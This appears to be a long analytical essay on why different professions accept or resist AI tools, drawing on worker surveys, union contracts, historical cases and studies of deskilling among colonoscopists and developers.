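### Which tasks workers want AI to do

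Asking workers which AI tools they use is a poor way to learn what they want, because people use what they have. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked about wants directly. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations considered computer-based tasks from their own jobs. They rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task, if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

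The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Workers in that sector often welcomed help with the tedious parts of a job but not with the product itself. One asked for smoother workflow but "no content creation". Editing was the only occupation whose members mostly wanted human involvement to be essential throughout. Illustrators and designers gave similar answers in surveys of their own professions, but this survey also asked accountants and engineers the same question, and they answered differently.

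The study also compared workers' wishes with AI experts' ratings of what the technology could do. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match). Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (−0.28) and tasks where they worried about losing their job (−0.22). Both links are weak, and the survey had prompted people to think about enjoyment and job security just before they answered. Each occupation needed only ten respondents to qualify, so the result for editors could rest on very few people.

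Enjoyment can differ a lot within one job. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues had 202 American workers rate how pointless their tasks felt. The more pointless a task felt, the more they wanted AI to do it and the less human involvement they thought it needed. One nurse considered ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful and recording vital signs less so. Asking her whether she wanted "AI in nursing" would miss that distinction.

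*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 202 workers, found a problem with this division of labor. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with relationships and meeting people. If this holds more widely, the work that AI can most easily take is often work that people would rather keep. The sample is small, and the study measured exposure using patents, which may be an imperfect guide to what language models can do.

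The public's wishes also affect the demand for human work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the school's survey of 2,357 American adults, who judged which occupations they would let AI take over. They supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time and 58% if it became better and cheaper, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026). Resistance was strongest for work that depends on trust, care and human meaning. Respondents were judging other people's jobs, and someone who would automate translation might feel differently if she were a translator.

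### Expected and actual job loss

Hartley and colleagues asked workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

Gallup's similar figure is a share of workers, not an average of their risk estimates. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reported that in February 2026, 18% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI, robots or other new technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. If eight workers in ten put their risk at 5% and the other two put it at 80%, the average is 20%, and Gallup would probably count two workers in ten. If all ten put their risk at 20%, the average is the same, but Gallup might count none. The real answers look more like the first case, since about half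 of the non-users put their risk below 5%.

People who used AI more were also more afraid of it. Among users with similar jobs and backgrounds, every ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of their chance of losing their job. Nearly half of the less fearful users used AI for writing, compared with a third of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming or technology design. Hartley and colleagues think people worry more when they watch AI do the core of their job than when it only helps with drafting. Drafting is the core of the job for a translator or a copywriter, so the same explanation would predict more fear among those who use AI for writing. Fear could also lead to heavier use, if anxious workers practice with AI to protect themselves.

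Job data did not show these losses. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no statistically significant change in job postings up to February 2025 or in layoffs up to November 2025. For an increase of ten percentage points in predicted AI use, they could rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8%, so a moderate loss remains possible. Using one alternative measure of exposure, based largely on actual use of Anthropic's models, they found a significant fall of 11%. They distrust this result because firms that were already cutting costs may have turned to AI more.

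The data also end before the newest coding agents, so the workers may still be right. An average across occupations could miss losses in a small one. Illustrators could lose half their commissions without changing national layoff figures, since many of them have no employer to lay them off.

### Having a say, and what individual surveys miss

Henseke's study comes closest to testing whether workers with more control take up AI more readily. It measures influence with four questions, including whether employers consult workers before setting objectives and whether workers can affect decisions that matter for their work. Among about 28,000 employees, AI exposure predicted use more strongly for those with more influence, even after Henseke adjusted for education and type of task. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with an additional 1.6 percentage points of AI use for every standard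 deviation increase in influence. That is a modest difference in a workforce where 12% used AI. Freedom to choose the order, method and speed of one's own tasks made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

This study measured influence at work generally rather than influence over AI, and use of AI rather than approval of it. Employers may also give better tools to the people they consult. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, found that training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. Sandrine Cazes, writing for the OECD, reported better working conditions in firms that had adopted AI and had some form of worker representation. Both findings are correlations, and an employer that consults its staff probably treats them well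 in other ways.

Few workers get that say. In a survey of 37,500 people in 30 countries by the staffing company Adecco, 30% said their employer consulted them on ways of working with AI (Euronews, 2025). In a 2026 poll by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, only 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them (The Union Advocate, *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails*, 2026). The federation commissioned the poll to support its own campaign, but a question about whether an employer has disclosed something is harder to slant than one about feelings.

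Some surveys count terms that workers negotiated collectively. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that about 38% of American union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common kind required employers to notify workers, much like the terms nurses won at Mount Sinai. Members don't always know what their contract contains, so the true share could be higher or lower. In Germany, elected works councils can negotiate agreements with a company on behalf of its staff. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a survey of these councils, found four companies with a specialized AI agreement in 2024 and 31 in 2025. The numbers are small, but they show that workers' representatives can set terms for AI without a strike or a lawsuit, through agreements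 that rarely make the news.

These counts are separate from the surveys of use and attitudes, which would class both an illustrator suing Stability AI and one who had never thought about AI as non-users. Surveys leave out freelancers even more often. Gallup's AI surveys cover people who work for organizations, Henseke's analysis of influence covers only employees, and the 11 Danish occupations include neither translators nor illustrators. As a result, large surveys are worst at describing the professions with the strongest complaints about pay.

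Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) found that 71% of American adults approved of labor unions in August 2026 and 9% belonged to one, but its published questions on unions don't mention AI. The poll interviewed 1,200 people, only about 110 of them union members, which is too few to compare nurses with screenwriters even if it had asked about AI. Gallup's February survey of AI at work was about twenty times as large. At the national membership rate of 10%, it would have included roughly 2,400 union members. One extra question, about union membership, would have shown whether members use AI less or object to it more than nonmembers in the same occupation.

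## Which explanations fit the cases

Large surveys of workers rarely cover both AI and unions, so they can't show whether reasons to resist matter more than the power to resist. Comparing the six professions is a cruder test, but it covers both reasons and power. The table shows how the eight candidate explanations applied to each profession when its response to AI took shape, so the screenwriters' row leaves out the protections they won in 2023.

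| Profession | Exposure | AI output can replace the product | Who gains from faster work | Who decides on use | Checking AI output | Training without consent | AI does the part they value | Bargaining power | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | High | Partly | Studio | Studio | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Strong | Strike, contract |
| Developers | High | Partly | Mostly employer | Mostly developer | Easy | Yes | Partly | Little used | Wide use |
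| Translators | High | Often | Agency, client | Agency, client | Hard | Rarely raised | Yes | Weak | Use at lower rates |
| Illustrators | High | Often | Client | Illustrator | Easy for client | Yes | Yes | Weak, but own copyrights | Refusal, lawsuits |
| Doctors | Growing | Not yet | Shared | Mostly doctor | Easy for notes | Rarely raised | Not yet | Individual | Wide use |
| Nurses | Partial | Partly | Hospital | Manager | Easy | Rarely raised | Partly | Strong | Strikes, contract clauses |

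No single factor separates the professions that accept AI from those that oppose it. Control over use comes closest, because developers and doctors mostly decide for themselves whether to use it, while screenwriters, translators and nurses mostly couldn't. Illustrators are an exception, since they are free to ignore image generators but still oppose them.

### Exposure and substitution

Exposure to AI alone does not explain how professions responded. Screenwriters, developers, translators and illustrators are all exposed, but they responded differently. Developers are the clearest counterexample, because AI can do much of their work and most of them like the tools.

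Exposure predicts whether workers use AI much better than it predicts whether they approve of it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, and that use rose with an occupation's exposure score. Henseke cites American figures for use that range from nearly half of workers in computer and mathematical jobs to one in eight in personal services. But Henseke notes that use varies widely among occupations with similar exposure, so exposure leaves a lot unexplained even about use.

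The substitution explanation predicts opposition wherever a buyer can use the machine's output instead of the worker's. Illustrators fit it best. Translators fit if quiet discontent counts as opposition. Nurses don't fit well, because their unions have gone on strike partly over AI, even though a score that estimates how ill a patient is doesn't provide any nursing. Nurses respond that a hospital can use the score to schedule fewer of them, which partly fits the explanation.

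Developers are again the hardest case. A coding agent takes a description and returns working code, which is much of what an employer pays a developer for. One could argue that the agent doesn't replace the developer because the employer still needs somebody to decide what to build and to notice when the result is wrong, but this argument is weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2024. If employers stop needing developers for this, the substitution explanation predicts that developers' opinion of the tools will fall even though the tools will have improved.

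### Which part of the job the machine takes

It is more useful to ask what kind of work AI leaves for people than whether it replaces them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that workers must be able to do every task the machine can't. If the machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and the number of jobs falls. If the machine takes the difficult tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and the number of jobs rises.

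Their example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still solved problems and made decisions. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took some training and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
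|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while 31% of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, and their number nearly tripled. A measure of exposure to computers would have put both groups in the same category.

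Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation automated taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

The pattern held on average across 303 American occupations, but it was modest. When the expertise an occupation required fell by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wages grew a little under 2% less. Changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth.

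The theory does help explain why doctors and nurses react differently, which exposure to AI does not. An AI scribe types up the visit, which is among the least expert parts of a doctor's job. An acuity score takes over part of a nurse's judgment about how much care a patient needs and leaves the physical work to the nurse. The theory would predict a different reaction from doctors if diagnostic software took over the expert part of their job.

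The theory is hard to apply to translators because it isn't obvious which part of translation is the expert part. If the expert part is drafting, machine drafts should lower pay and bring in newcomers. If it is noticing that a fluent sentence is wrong, pay should rise as less capable translators leave the profession. Per-word rates have fallen and many translators report less work, which matches neither prediction.

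The most likely reason is that Autor and Thompson's model assumes cheaper output attracts enough extra orders to keep employment up. They concede that demand might instead run out. They also found that occupations shrink when they lose tasks of any level, and machine drafts may have had that effect too.

Agencies price post-editing as a lesser skill, but the history of proofreading gives some reason to doubt that it is one. By Autor and Thompson's measure, proofreading came to require more expertise between 1977 and 2018 because its mechanical parts, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side, disappeared.

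The model also predicts pay and employment, not attitudes. An accounting clerk in 1980 had good reason to fear computers because nearly a third of those jobs were about to disappear, although the clerks who stayed benefited. An established inventory clerk would have kept the job, but at declining pay. Either clerk could have wanted a union to step in, the first to protect jobs and the second to protect pay.

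### Looms and typesetting machines

Older disputes over machinery can help show whether workers' power matters separately from their grievances. Between 1811 and 1816, groups of English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines. They included croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, a skill that new shearing frames made unnecessary. Parliament had banned workers from combining to raise wages, so they couldn't lawfully strike for better terms. In 1812 it made breaking the machines punishable by death.

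The hand-loom weavers who competed with power looms in the following decades are a closer match for freelance translators. They worked at home and were paid by the piece, at rates that fell for years. Parliament rejected their petitions for a minimum rate.

American newspaper printers did much better. The Linotype, which spread in the 1890s, let an operator cast a line of type from a keyboard, replacing the hand compositor's central skill. The printers' union accepted the machine but insisted that its members run it at union pay, and largely succeeded. Even a short strike was expensive for publishers because they couldn't sell yesterday's edition.

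The printers' bargain resembles the screenwriters' 2023 agreement, which let studios use AI without reducing writers' fees. If the threat of substitution alone explained resistance, printers would have fought the Linotype as croppers fought the shearing frame. But newspapers were also growing quickly in the 1890s, which made the union's terms cheaper for publishers to accept. These episodes are also famous, and trades that adjusted quietly left less of a record.

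### Fear, pay and control

Fear of losing one's job doesn't predict who refuses AI tools. American workers who use AI more tend to be more afraid of it, and the more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming. Writers outside the screenwriters' guild have no contract to protect their fees, yet 61% of those in the Gotham Ghostwriters survey used AI.

Fear gives people more reason to vote together than to refuse AI individually, but it can't explain why illustrators went to court while developers, who are also afraid, have hardly organized.

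The next explanation is that people object when somebody else keeps the gain, but developers mostly don't object even though their employers take most of what they gain from AI. The cases better fit a narrower version, in which people object when AI cuts what they earn for the same piece of work. This happened to translators, it happens to illustrators who lose commissions altogether, and screenwriters feared it. Salaries protect developers and many doctors from such cuts, at least in the short run. The narrower version doesn't explain nurses, whose pay did not fall but who are among the best-organized opponents of AI.

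Control over use fits the nurses well, and it also fits the doctors, developers and translators. It doesn't fit the illustrators, who can choose their own tools but have no say over whether a client generates a picture instead of hiring them. Stretching "control" to cover the client's choice would make it mean the same thing as substitution.

Gallup's survey is consistent with the view that control matters, since leaders choose the tools and also use them more. Kemp reports that in organizations that provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use them at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. But Kemp points out that leaders also spend more of their time on writing, planning and analysis, where the tools are easy to apply.

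### Checking, consent and authorship

The expectation that easy checking helps acceptance holds for developers, who can run the code. The opposite holds for illustrators, because their clients can judge a picture at a glance. The important factor seems to be who can check. A worker is in a comfortable position when she can easily check the output and her client or employer can't do it without her, as when a doctor corrects a draft note.

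Open-source maintainers have to check code that strangers can generate with little effort, and that burden is a main reason for their bans on AI code. These bans are the best evidence that a group's response to AI depends on who has to check the output, because they come from within programming, the profession that likes AI most. Maintainers share other programmers' training and tools, and often their employers, but differ in who has to do the checking.

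Training AI on a profession's work without consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for opposition. Nurses organized without that grievance, and most developers protested little when AI companies trained models on their public code. The grievance does help predict whom a profession opposes. Illustrators and screenwriters have aimed lawsuits, legal briefs and lobbying at AI companies, whereas nurses have dealt almost entirely with hospitals.

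Authorship is the hardest explanation to test, because the professions that sign their work are also the ones whose finished product AI can imitate. Mao and Zheng found that relying too heavily on generative AI, especially for complex tasks, harmed translators' professional identity, which fits the explanation. But they did not compare this effect with that of lower rates, so their study can't show which matters more. Illustrators may feel the loss of authorship more strongly, since clients often hire them for a personal style.

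### Reasons first, then power

These tests suggest that workers have reason to resist AI when it replaces what they sell, lowers their pay, takes over their decisions, or is trained on their work without permission, and that the outcome then depends on their bargaining power. Screenwriters and nurses could stop their employers' work, so they got contract terms on AI. Illustrators had no common employer, but many own copyrights and could sue. Most translators have neither option, so they accept lower rates or leave the profession.

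Comparing unions within education tests the second step better than comparing whole professions, because education unions make similar complaints about AI but differ in strength. The Los Angeles teachers' union (UTLA, 2026) won a clause that forbids the school district to replace its members with AI without the union's written agreement. The district had faced a joint strike by teachers, administrators and support staff that would have closed its schools (ABC7, *LAUSD teachers, administrators ratify respective new contracts after strike averted*, 2026).

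Harvard refused a union's proposed AI clause. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves the university free to use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns in a committee.

Other agreements fall between these. According to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026), a national union, Eastern Illinois University agreed not to lay off union members as a direct result of generative AI, while Brown University promised its postdoctoral researchers only notice and discussion. The ranking roughly follows how much disruption each union could threaten, but there are other possible reasons for it. A school district with no plan to replace teachers gives up little by promising not to, and Harvard's union may have cared more about pay.

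Journalists also fit this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how NewsGuild members used public campaigns, and in some cases strikes, to win contract clauses that require journalists to oversee AI-assisted output. But the right to bargain often produces no agreement, or produces one only after a long time. In a survey of European service-sector unions cited in the same paper, 20% had a collective agreement covering AI and 42% were in talks about it.

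One problem with the two-step account is its long list of reasons for fighting AI. Developers have at least two of the four, since AI companies trained on their code without asking and some employers track how much they use AI, yet they mostly accept the tools. To predict anything with the account, we would have to specify how serious a grievance must be, and there is no good way to measure that. After the event, one can nearly always find a reason for a profession that fought and call the reasons mild for one that didn't.

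The two steps also affect each other. Screenwriters used their power to remove one of their reasons to oppose AI, because their contract now stops a studio from paying less for fixing an AI draft. Unions also look for issues that members will support. Nurses' unions were already fighting about staffing when AI arrived, and a strong union might start an AI campaign over a grievance that another profession would put up with. If so, developers are quiet partly because nobody has the job of asking them what they resent.

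"Bargaining power" is also too narrow a term for what some groups have. Open-source maintainers and art conventions can keep AI work out, but neither bargains with an employer. The second step fits these cases better if it covers any ability to refuse that puts someone else at a disadvantage.

### Objections to comparing professions

The table has six rows, but eight conditions that are each present or absent allow 256 combinations. Several conditions also occur together, as they do for freelancers, so comparing translators with developers can't show which of those conditions matters most.

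Comparing the same profession at different times helps test the explanations, because its training, law and customs stay much the same. Screenwriters made essentially the same AI demands in May and September 2023, but the studios first offered annual meetings and later agreed to enforceable rules on pay and disclosure. The main thing that had changed was the strike. Translators' position weakened instead. In 2022 most French translators in one survey refused post-editing, but by 2026 some freelancers were receiving requests for little else. Nothing suggests that translators had come to like post-editing. Adoption rose because they had fewer alternatives.

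Developers' opinion of AI tools fell between 2023 and 2025, even though the tools improved a great deal, and recovered only slightly in 2026. This goes against the common assumption that people warm to AI as it gets better. Each cell in the table is therefore dated, and the doctors' row is probably the most likely to change.

Professions are also divided internally. Mao and Zheng found that translators who rated their own AI skills highly were less troubled by the technology, and designers use image generators far more than illustrators do. A staff translator with medical expertise may have more in common with a salaried developer than with a generalist translator who works for agencies. It might be better to compare working arrangements than professions, but surveys and unions are mostly organized by profession, so the evidence is too.

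### Two predictions: lawyers and teachers

The two-step account was developed from other professions, so lawyers and teachers are a fairer test of it. Lawyers are highly exposed to AI because much of their work is reading and drafting. The law reserves some of that work for them, and partners own their firms and have a large say over how the firm uses AI. Few lawyers belong to a union.

Their main risk is that the gain from AI goes to clients. Suppose a firm charges £300 an hour and a contract review takes ten hours. If AI cuts that to five, the bill falls from £3,000 to £1,500, much as a translator's fee falls when the agency sends a machine draft. But the firm can switch to a fixed price, while the translator can't get the agency to change how it pays. The account therefore predicts wide use, conditional trust, almost no organized resistance, and arguments with clients about price.

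Two surveys by companies that sell legal software also found wide use of AI. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 British legal professionals used AI by mid-2026. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 86% of 300 lawyers and other staff in American corporate legal departments said their teams used generative AI for legal work, up from 23% in 2024.

Figures from other sources are lower. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that just over half of that group regularly use AI. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports that the share of firms with 20 or more lawyers that had fully introduced generative AI across several practice areas rose from 11% to 28% in a year. These figures don't conflict as much as they seem to, because "uses AI" can mean one search.

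Lawyers' trust in AI is conditional, as predicted. LexisNexis found that worry about inaccurate output was rising along with use, and that 81% of lawyers felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier. The company sells such sources, so it had an interest in that result.

Some of the adoption comes from outside pressure. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports a survey by the legal software company DISCO that found clients pressing lawyers to use AI. *Who is really benefiting from the legal AI boom?* (Neilson, 2026), in *Lawyers Weekly*, describes strain between lawyers and clients and doubts about whether clients benefit. The account predicted roughly this conflict. The absence of organized resistance is harder to confirm, because surveys of software use aren't designed to detect resistance.

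Based on the four reasons, teachers should be willing to use AI, like doctors, in their case for preparation. A teacher who generates a quiz can check it in a minute, and she keeps the saved time and her full salary. Teachers should also have little to resist, because schools still need an adult in the classroom. They resemble nurses in their power, though, so their unions could resist AI if they wanted to.

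The first half of this prediction holds. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 545 American teachers, which makes it better evidence than most surveys of a single profession. It found that 62% had used AI for work, and 69% of those users said it made them more productive. But 74% never used it during lessons. The pattern is similar in Britain, where 54% of teachers use AI to plan lessons and 11% use it while teaching, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*.

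Teachers also have a good deal of control. Ash and Senseman found in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that only 18% of American public school teachers had formal guidance, and that the guidance they did get mostly left the choice to them.

The second half fails. In the Ipsos survey, 40% of teachers thought AI's effect on schools was negative and only 9% thought it positive. Their unions have acted on that feeling:

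- About 6,000 San Francisco teachers went on strike in February 2026, and their settlement limits the use of AI, according to Truthout. Health coverage was the main demand, and the school district, SFUSD (2026), says the two sides had agreed on AI earlier.
- Seattle's educators' union opened its 2026 negotiations with SEA's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026), which would forbid the district to use AI to replace members' work without written agreement.
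- The 117,000-member union behind the Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) wants a moratorium on all generative AI products that students use directly in schools.

Fear for jobs explains little of this, since only 20% of teachers in the Ipsos survey expected AI to reduce the need for them and 68% disagreed. A local union's list of dangers in the Massachusetts toolkit does cover all four reasons in the account: lost jobs, faster work that leads to bigger workloads, reduced autonomy and stolen intellectual property. But the list begins with students relying on screens and avoiding thinking.

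In a survey, over half of teachers said AI made it harder for students to learn critical thinking, and 57% said it made it harder to assess what students know. 39% now require more work by hand because of AI.

The account therefore needs a fifth reason, that other people's use of AI can damage the work or people a professional is responsible for. This reason would also cover the maintainers who receive worthless code and the nurses who put patient safety ahead of their jobs. Adding a reason after a failed prediction makes the account easier to fit to any case, so the new reason would need its own test. One test would be whether teachers of subjects where students can easily hand in AI work, such as essay writing, oppose AI more than music or sport teachers do.

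The teachers' case also shows that a union's position and its members' views can differ. The Massachusetts Teachers Association calls AI literacy a "Trojan Horse", while 78% of teachers nationally told Ipsos that schools should teach responsible use of AI.

Teachers' unions have also made agreements directly with AI companies, which the screenwriters' guild has not managed. In September 2026, the AFT and New York City's teachers' union announced an agreement with Microsoft that sets legally enforceable safety and privacy standards for schools that use its products (Merod, 2026, *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*). In November, the AFT announced a similar agreement with Anthropic that also covers teachers' control over the tools (AFT, 2026; NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic*).

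Neither the teachers' union nor the screenwriters' union can strike against Microsoft or Anthropic. But these companies want to sell to schools, and teachers can make it hard to introduce a product there. Screenwriters have less leverage, because an AI company that has already trained on their scripts needs nothing more from them.

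## How people lose the ability to check AI's work

The Montefiore nurses won a contractual right to override AI decisions about care, but that right helps patients only if nurses can tell when the software is wrong, and having the right doesn't give them that skill.

### What a checker needs

Suppose a machine has translated the leaflet for a blood-thinning drug. The draft reads smoothly, but it tells patients they may take aspirin with the tablets, when the original warns them not to. To catch and correct this error, a translator needs four things. She needs to read both languages well and know enough about the drug to find the sentence alarming. She needs recent practice, so that she notices the mismatch even with 3,000 words still to go. She also needs time to compare the draft with the original, and the authority to change the sentence or send the job back if the whole draft has similar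 errors.

People need time, knowledge and authority to stop an AI's error, and lacking any one of these can let it through. An excellent translator whose rate for editing machine translations leaves her six seconds a word may never look at the original sentence. A student with a whole day to check an answer may not know that a drug combination is dangerous. A nurse may see that a patient's score is wrong but be unable to change it.

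People lose these things in different ways, so the remedies differ. An expert who stops doing the work gets rusty but can practice again. A beginner who lets AI do the work from the start has no skill to recover. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "deskilling" for the expert's loss and treats it as the easiest kind to detect, because earlier assessments show that the person used to be competent. No such record exists for the beginner. Employers and clients can take away time and authority by cutting rates or changing procedures, without affecting anyone's skill. And a person who has all four can still approve an error because the AI was right the last fifty times.

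### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation causes this problem in industrial plants run largely by computers. Engineers automate the parts of a process they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than running the plant normally, because machines tend to fail in unusual conditions and the operator has to work out what is happening under pressure. But operators who seldom run the plant by hand get little practice at controlling it, so they are less prepared to take over.

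Bainbridge, a psychologist, noticed that the first operators of automated plants had skills from running manual ones that their successors would lack. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to intervene. She doubted that a person could judge a computer's decisions when engineers had installed it because it made better decisions than people. That doubt now applies to medicine, where Microsoft's system has outscored doctors on very hard diagnoses.

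Her five-page paper presents an argument without any new experiments. One response to that argument is to schedule practice, as airlines do when they have pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators that they may never face in flight. Somebody has to pay for this practice, though. A freelance translator who spends every Friday translating from scratch to maintain her skills gives up a day of paid post-editing.

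### Skills that fade: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence that experts' skills decline without practice comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools now analyze the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that resembles a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether doctors had the tool, so they still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards.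 The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have seen a different mix of patients. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centers with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which may partly have been a return to their normal rates. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites published criticism that it did not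 fall significantly.

The results with AI are another reason for caution. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. AI tools have raised detection in many trials, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the software was on or off.

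*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that followed doctors for longer. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian rates count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, while the Polish rates count patients with an adenoma, so the table is useful for comparing periods but not countries.

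| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent gain among the less experienced, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Three of those seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial does not rule out a loss either, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

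*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the doctors had not forgotten how to look, and their attention recovered once they stopped using AI. That would be encouraging for anyone trying to restore a skill, but most people who check AI's work will keep using AI every day, so their lapse would be permanent. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established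 solution against deskilling right now".

### Skills that never form

Beginners are a separate problem, because they need to make mistakes that AI can help them avoid. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a code library that none of them had used, which helps programmers write software that does several things at once. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or even for the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

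The developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions about reading code. The group without AI ran into more errors and fixed them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is probably how they learned to debug. A developer who reviews AI code needs to be able to debug more than to remember the library's commands.

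Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The trial is therefore about learning something new, which experienced developers also have to do whenever their tools change.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

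| What the developers did with AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
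| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as well as the developers who worked by hand. So people could use AI and still learn, at least if they kept asking why. Those who had AI do the checking scored lowest. But the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came minutes after the task, and nobody knows how the two groups would have compared a month later.

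*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with many more people and an even shorter exposure. In the first experiment, 305 people did fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then tried three more without help. Those who had used AI got 57% of the last problems right, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. That comparison was flawed because the AI had helped some people with weak math pass the researchers' check on basic ability. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers tested ability beforehand, and the gap narrowed from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%).

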